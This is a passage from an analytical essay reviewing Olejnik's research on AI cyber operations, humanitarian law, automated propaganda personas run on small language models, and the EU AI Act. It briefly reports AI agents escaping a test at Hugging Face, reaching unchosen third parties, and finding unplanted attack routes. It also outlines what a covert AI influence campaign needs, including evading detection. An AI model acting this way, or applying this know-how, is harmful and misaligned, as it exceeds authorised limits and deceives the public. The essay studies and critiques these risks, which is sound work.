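Events since April support Olejnik on that point. The Hugging Face agent made its own tools, and the models in AISI's December test found routes that nobody had planted. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or carry out a novel attack from start to finish on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told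 organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The other half of Maschmeyer's theory, which concerns detection, has not been disproved so far, mainly because AISI's test could not properly test it. The simulated network had no active defenders trying to detect the intruder, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor solved any of Irregular's challenges at the highest level, which is presumably closer to what a state would attempt against a well-protected rival.

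### The Red Cross report

In November 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought technical experts to Geneva for three days to work out what cyber operations could do to civilians in war. Olejnik, then the ICRC's scientific adviser on cyber, and Laurent Gisel, a senior legal adviser, organised the meeting, drafted the background paper and prepared the report, *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations*. They published a summary, *Potential human costs of cyber operations*, on 29 May 2019. The report records the experts' views, so its findings are not simply Olejnik's opinions.

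It raises four main concerns:

- Some infrastructure is especially vulnerable, above all health care, where devices may stay in use for years without security updates.
- A victim may overreact, because spying and sabotage begin with the same steps and the difference often shows only at the end.
- Cyber tools spread easily, since others can steal, alter and reuse them.
- It is hard to establish who carried out an attack, and therefore to hold anyone to the law.

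The report's findings are less alarming than its title. The experts thought serious damage to the core of the internet was unlikely, and found that many past operations had been precisely targeted. They knew of no one who had attacked health care intending to kill, but added that few people investigated such incidents thoroughly. A July 2025 issue of TechLetters carried the headline "First death by cyberattack".

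Two passages that Olejnik picks out in his commentary *ICRC report on cyberoperations* read differently in light of AI agents. According to the first, an attack on industrial systems takes between a few people and a hundred, most often tens, along with much experience and equipment. This need for people was a partial safeguard, which AI agents may remove. According to the second, armed forces in war may have to act fast "at the expense of stealth". Maschmeyer considers detection a serious setback for the attacker, but an army that wants a power station off for one night may not care who notices. Easily detected AI attacks could therefore be more useful in war than in peacetime espionage.

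### Distinction, proportionality and "attack"

International humanitarian law limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, whichever side started it. Under the rule of *distinction*, they must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

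Both rules depend heavily on what counts as an *attack*. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A cyber operation that kills people or wrecks machinery qualifies. Copying secrets does not. Governments and lawyers disagree about an operation that only stops a system from working. ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts* (2019) treats disabling a computer or network as an attack, whether the means are bombs or code, but a narrower reading requires physical damage or injury. On the narrower reading, an army could shut down a civilian payment system without breaking the rules on attacks. (Most "AI cyberattacks" in the news are not attacks in this legal sense at all.)

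*On civilian harms from military cyber operations*, Olejnik's review of an ICRC report, considers proportionality in practice. In one of the report's cases, an attacker enters a local power grid only to cut off a military base, but the defenders think the whole grid is under attack and shut it down, so civilians lose electricity too. The ICRC's experts also suggested that an attacker could spare a port's civilian traffic by corrupting only the military cargo data. Olejnik replies that the port would close anyway as a precaution, much as Ireland's health service shut down many of its systems after an attack. If he is right, a commander who weighs only the direct effects of the malicious code will underestimate the civilian harm.

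The same report recommends keeping a cyber tool under direct human command throughout its use as the most reliable way to avoid unexpected harm. Olejnik objects that this works only if the operators understand the consequences of what they do. Autonomous agents make the problem worse, because the recommendation assumes that an operator approves each step, and nobody can review 160 actions an hour with much care. In the summer incidents, agents also reached third parties that no one had chosen as targets. In wartime, that would be a problem of distinction even before proportionality was considered.

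### Civilians, companies and autonomous weapons

Olejnik worries more broadly that technology blurs the line between those who fight and those whom the law protects. In a June 2022 *Wired* essay, quoted at length in *Smartphones and Civilians in Wartime* (Schneier, 2022), he considers civilians who use a phone app to report enemy movements to their army. Civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". He writes that they may lose it by using the app, but not merely by having it installed.

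Civilians who have reported nothing are also in danger, because when some civilians report troop positions by phone, soldiers may start to suspect any civilian with a phone. Opinio Juris' *Learning Lessons from Ukraine* (2025) describes the first war crimes trial in Ukraine, in which a Russian soldier was convicted of shooting a civilian he suspected of reporting his position by phone.

In *Cyberattacks, information operations, AI and lethal autonomous weapons systems challenge our realm*, an undated post apparently from 2024, Olejnik warns that a technology company that provides an army with cloud computing, communications or cybersecurity risks having the enemy treat its buildings, and even its employees, as military objectives. He advises civilians not to become a military objective voluntarily, "especially unconsciously". The warning is important, but it treats buildings and employees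 alike when the law applies a different test to each. A data centre can become a lawful target through its military use, while its employees remain civilians unless they personally take a direct part in the hostilities. They may still die in a lawful strike on the building. CADE describes a newer study by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy that also calls for more clarity about companies' roles.

Olejnik discusses AI in only a few sentences of the post. He writes that AI and autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention, raise concerns about accountability, compliance with the law and indiscriminate harm, but he gives no example and proposes no rule. The ICRC's president has gone further, joining the UN Secretary-General in calling for new prohibitions and restrictions on such weapons, according to Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of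 the Red Cross*.

Accountability is also a separate question from who counts as a civilian, because a weapon can choose its own targets even where everyone's status is clear. Both problems arise in cases like the phone app, though Olejnik doesn't connect them. If a soldier can't tell whether a person with a phone is calling home or directing artillery, a machine that judges by outward behaviour will have trouble telling too, and it may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices.

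Olejnik thinks humanitarian law covers cyber operations in an armed conflict, and that a well-prepared operation can respect distinction and proportionality. He finds the rules clearer in war than in peace, which he calls "somewhat counter-intuitive". The main gap is that states have not settled how far they may go in peacetime, when an operation that began as spying can turn into sabotage. Some protections are impractical even in war. One proposal would mark hospitals' and power companies' networks digitally, as a red cross marks an ambulance, but governments often keep their lists of critical systems secret.

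The peacetime gap matters most for AI. The Chinese campaign of 2025, the Mexican theft and the break-in at Hugging Face all happened outside armed conflict, so the rules of distinction and proportionality did not apply to them. The Hugging Face break-in happened because a company lost control of a test, so there was no hostile state to accuse.

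## Automated propaganda and the EU AI Act

Olejnik's main AI research covers information operations. In August 2025 he tested whether *small language models* could consistently write as an invented political commenter without anyone checking their output. He uses the term for models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which can run on ordinary hardware. He ran his on a powerful laptop.

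### The experiment

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) uses 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster can mark the comment that changed their mind.

Olejnik wrote eight personas, each with an ideology, a communication style, a tone and an instruction, such as to disagree or to be curious. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. Four models wrote as every persona: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome. In *response mode*, the model read a thread's original post and replied to it. In *engagement mode*, it also read the winning comment and replied to that instead. Running the four models as eight personas on 180 threads in both modes produced 11,520 texts.

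A local copy of Qwen3 then scored the texts. *Persona fidelity* measures how well a text matches the assigned character, with each part scored from 1 to 5:

persona fidelity = (style + tone + stance) ÷ 3

*Ideology adherence* looks only at the politics:

ideology adherence = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence (1 to 5) is how closely the content fits the ideology, and intensity (1 to 5) is how forcefully the text expresses it. The marker is 1 if the text contains typical cues, such as nationalist themes for the far right, and 0 otherwise. A text with an adherence of 4, an intensity of 3 and a marker of 1 gets 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.4. The highest possible score is 4.6.

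For the four far-left and far-right personas, Olejnik also measured the share of "extreme" texts, meaning texts with both high intensity and a marker. The table gives each model's averages, first in response mode and then in engagement mode.

| Model | Persona fidelity | Ideology adherence | Extreme texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 4.20 → 4.21 | 3.47 → 3.95 | 49.4% → 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 4.39 → 4.34 | 3.75 → 4.05 | 63.5% → 85.4% |
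| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.13 → 4.14 | 3.45 → 3.88 | 43.3% → 72.5% |
| Qwen3 | 4.07 → 4.05 | 3.39 → 3.92 | 42.4% → 69.2% |

Olejnik calls the first of his two conclusions "persona-over-model", meaning that the design of the persona matters more than the choice of model. Differences between models account for at most about 5% of the variation in fidelity and adherence. In engagement mode, average adherence ranges from about 3.5 for the formal, condescending moderate to just over 4.5 for the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona, a much larger difference than between any two models.

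This is convincing for these four models, which are fairly alike, but it provides little evidence about much weaker or stronger ones. The choice of model also mattered more for some personas than it did on average. With the concise, motivational far-left persona, 59% of Qwen3's texts were extreme, compared with 90% of Gemma's.

Olejnik also concludes that arguing makes the personas more extreme. The share of extreme texts rose by 22 to 29 percentage points in every model, while fidelity hardly changed. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because in engagement mode the judge model was also given the comment the persona was attacking, and the same words can look more partisan next to an opponent's. Olejnik could have checked this by scoring the ideology of the same replies with and without the thread, as he did for fidelity.

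The judge classified none of the 11,520 texts as a refusal. Any safety training these models had didn't stop them from playing political extremists on ordinary discussion topics.

### How far to trust the scores

No human rated any of the texts. The judge, Qwen3, was also one of the four generators, so it might have favoured its own writing, but it came last in fidelity in both modes. Olejnik repeated the scoring with the judge's randomness switched off, and the averages changed by at most 0.06. The scores are therefore repeatable, but the judge could still have made the same mistakes each time.

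An example in the paper's appendix suggests what such a mistake might be. In a thread about whether the chicken or the egg came first, the sarcastic far-right persona mocks the idea that something "evolved" into a chicken. The judge scored the reply 5 out of 5 for far-right politics, mostly because of its sarcasm and contempt. The judge's explanation also quotes phrases, such as "liberal mental gymnastics", that are not in the printed reply. Several separate scoring passes quote the same missing phrases, so Olejnik probably printed the wrong reply.

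More seriously, the judge may have scored rudeness as ideology. The results are consistent with this, since 94 to 97% of this persona's texts in engagement mode counted as extreme, compared with 37 to 67% for the empathetic, analytical far-right persona.

The experiment also didn't measure persuasion or test whether a persona holds up over a long conversation, since each text was a single reply. Olejnik nevertheless concludes that fully automated influence operations are feasible on ordinary hardware. He says such a system needs a model, a persona, a memory, rules for deciding when to act, and a way to post without getting caught. He tested the first two and added an automatic judge. He considers the rest a matter of integration, which is plausible, but keeping hundreds of accounts running while a platform tries to remove them may well be the hardest part.

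### A simulated campaign

A year later, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) put more of the parts together. The researchers simulated a social network with 10,000 users, all played by AI. In half of the runs they added 1,000 AI operators and an AI manager, which took a campaign through ten phases, from studying the audience to revising the message. They measured the effect by comparing each run with a matching one that had no campaign:

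effect = change in opinion with the campaign − change without it

On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13, while trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. These are averages over 13 pairs of runs.

Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. A judge model scores how persuasive a post is. When a simulated user sees the post, a formula multiplies that score by the user's trust in the source and several other settings, and shifts the user's opinion by the result. The researchers wrote this formula, so opinions were almost certain to shift somewhat once the operators' posts reached simulated users. The simulation is better evidence that AI agents can run every phase of a campaign without step-by-step human direction.

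Olejnik's own announcement, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, is bolder and says that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". It explains that the platform was simulated, but a simulated platform has no moderators unless someone adds them. The announcement is slightly at odds with an earlier post, *Exaggerated claims of disinformation efficiency considered harmful*, in which Olejnik warns against exaggerating the importance of disinformation.

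### Do covert actors avoid hosted models?

Olejnik predicted that serious propagandists would avoid hosted models such as ChatGPT, which run on the provider's servers. The provider can see what its users ask for, close their accounts and expose their campaign. He wrote in TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* that closed models are "unlikely to be used operationally". His essay for King's College London, *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), adds that companies' regular threat reports therefore probably capture little serious activity.

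According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier resumed using the company's models and also used other firms' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to write posts and batches of short comments for accounts that seemed to be based in different parts of the world. In June 2026 OpenAI reported two campaigns that probably originated in China, and in August it reported a Russian one built around a website with copied academic work.

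The two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, are the most useful test. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI rated it Category 5, higher than any campaign it had disrupted before. The Iranian one invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

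The operators' use of ChatGPT partly supports Olejnik's position. The Russians mainly used it to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But they also made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranians used ChatGPT to polish articles, pitch them to editors and write social media comments, which drew little attention.

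He was right about the danger. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians' updates to their bosses helped reveal campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. But he was wrong to assume that the danger would deter operators. Those who lose their accounts can open new ones, and for many a better or more convenient model is apparently worth the risk.

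Olejnik also predicted that propagandists would run open-weight models themselves. The best evidence for this comes from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that publishes invented or distorted news on imitation media websites. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 of its French articles from 84 sites. On 50 of the sites, they found stray model output that had been published by mistake. One article ended with a ten-point checklist on which the model had ticked off its instructions, which included condemning Macron and Zelensky, speaking well of Putin and mentioning no other media.

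Insikt Group, a threat research team, had concluded that the operators ran uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own machines. Icard and colleagues tested this by asking seven models to rewrite the articles, along with ordinary French press articles. A model tends to change AI-written text less than human text, particularly text resembling its own. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the press articles, but so did two Mistral models, one of which showed the strongest effect. The test supports the claim that the operators used Llama, but it doesn't distinguish Llama from Mistral and can't show whose computer a model ran on.

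Olejnik expected broad deployment of such systems "as early as 2026". Storm-1516 was already publishing AI-written articles in 2025, before he made the forecast, but it rewrote news in bulk rather than conversing as a persona. Nobody yet knows whether propagandists more often use hosted or local models, because OpenAI sees only its own users and a careful operator with a local model leaves much less evidence.

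### Does consistency give a campaign away?

Olejnik argues that AI personas are too consistent, and that defenders should therefore look more closely at accounts that keep the same stance and rhetoric whatever the topic. In his experiment, ideology scores varied little from one text to the next. The standard deviation for the typical persona was about 6% of the average.

Olejnik had no human accounts to compare with the personas. Many real people give the same angry answer to everything, and a detector that flags them would do harm. The personas also weren't equally stable. The paper says that extreme personas are more consistent than moderate ones, yet the two that varied most in ideology were a far-left and a far-right persona. An operator who learned of such a detector could tell the model to vary its positions occasionally.

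His later work relies on this signal much less. *IO Factory* warns that single posts or accounts may not reveal a campaign, and that defenders need to examine the collective behavior of many accounts. The King's College essay had already listed such signs, including simultaneous bursts of replies, recurring phrases and shared servers. He advises tracking the infrastructure, since an operator can swap a model in an afternoon but needs longer to rebuild everything else.

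Careless mistakes exposed Storm-1516. Besides the leaked instructions, nearly 10% of its articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the mainstream press. Olejnik had expected such surface flaws to become rarer as models improved. That may still happen, but in this case the flaws were more useful than any measure of personality.

### Political persuasion and "Propaganda"

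*Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026), published in January, supplies the missing evidence on persuasion, mainly from a 2025 study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, with support from one in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues. Lin and colleagues had people talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish elections. The conversations shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Tailoring the message to the individual helped little. Including more factual-sounding claims did help, and Olejnik says their number explained 44% of the persuasive effect.

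Olejnik reasonably concludes that the claims need only sound plausible. He also quotes a more hopeful passage from Lin and colleagues, who found that accuracy did not predict persuasion in either direction. A chatbot therefore gained little by misleading people, and an honest campaign could use the same method.

Olejnik then connects these results to his own, writing that agents become "more convincing" when they have to make a counter-argument. But his experiment found that they became more partisan, which isn't the same as more convincing and may even put readers off. Study participants have also agreed to talk to a chatbot, while most people on social media can scroll past, so the results may not carry over. Larger models persuade better, which gives propagandists a reason to use the hosted models he expects them to avoid. He partly addresses this in his 2025 paper, citing Hackenburg and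 colleagues, who found that a small Llama model with special training matched GPT-4o in several settings.

In the version on his blog, *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, he doubts that the Polish part of the *Nature* study was entirely fair, because the chatbot's texts relied heavily on spin already circulating in the campaign. He still finds the size of the effect interesting.

Olejnik also writes in the January essay that, to his knowledge, no state agency or platform systematically identifies influence operations that use AI on a large scale. This claim was too sweeping. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had described Storm-1516's AI-rewritten articles in 2025, and OpenAI had been publishing its reports for nearly two years.

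His book *Propaganda: From Disinformation and Influence to Operations and Information Warfare* (CRC Press, 2024) discusses such techniques as part of information warfare more broadly. The 2025 paper cites the book at the end of its list of what an automated campaign needs, which closes with posting tools, disguised network connections and basic operational security. These needs are relevant to both the experiment and the persuasion studies, because writing a good message is only one stage of an operation.

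### Undisclosed AI accounts under the AI Act

In *Filling social media with indistinguishable AI-bots is illegal with EU AI Act*, Olejnik responds to Meta's idea, reported in the press in December 2024, of adding AI-run accounts to its platforms. He bases his case on Article 50 of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Article 50(1) requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. An account made to look like a real user can hardly rely on that exception. Article 50(2) requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content. He adds that the notice to users must be accessible, so that a blind user, for instance, can find out that a reply came from a bot.

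He is right about accounts that converse with people, though "is illegal" was premature when he wrote it, because Article 50 has applied only since 2 August 2026. Malwarebytes (2026) lists the duty of chatbots to identify themselves among the rules that took effect that day. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its "digital omnibus", giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The proposal did not change Article 50(1), which is the core of his argument.

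The word "indistinguishable" also goes too far. The Act requires disclosure, and a bot with a clear label may write exactly like a person.

Article 50 is harder to apply to accounts that never converse. According to GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, it is unclear whether the article covers an agent's actions, such as likes and shares, which can make an opinion look popular without any text. Article 50(4), which Olejnik doesn't mention, is the closest fit for articles like those of Storm-1516. It requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

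The AI Act does little against the determined threat actors who worry Olejnik most. He acknowledges in TechLetters that they will not label their bots. Some may not be breaking the Act, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 50 can make Meta be transparent, but authorities have to find a covert campaign before they can enforce any law against it.

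### Elections and cybersecurity duties

Olejnik ends the persuasion essay by saying that political influence through AI will need regulation "sooner or later". Neither version of the essay mentions that the AI Act already contains some. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote, which would probably cover his example of a local candidate whose chatbot tries to persuade voters around the clock.

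High-risk systems must also meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, which Olejnik examined while the law was still a draft. *Technically-focused analysis of AI Regulation* calls the EU's attempt "pretty ambitious" and pays particular attention to cybersecurity and privacy. Article 15 of the 2021 draft required high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave. It named data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes).

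The final text kept both and added two more threats: tampering with ready-made components that go into a model, and attacks on confidentiality. It also requires developers to detect and respond to attacks as well as prevent them. It does not name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits the description of an input designed to make a model go wrong. A campaign's chatbot would therefore need protection against a voter who tries to hijack it. An ordinary AI browser is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not apply to it. The Commission's 2025 proposal also included postponing the high-risk duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as elections.
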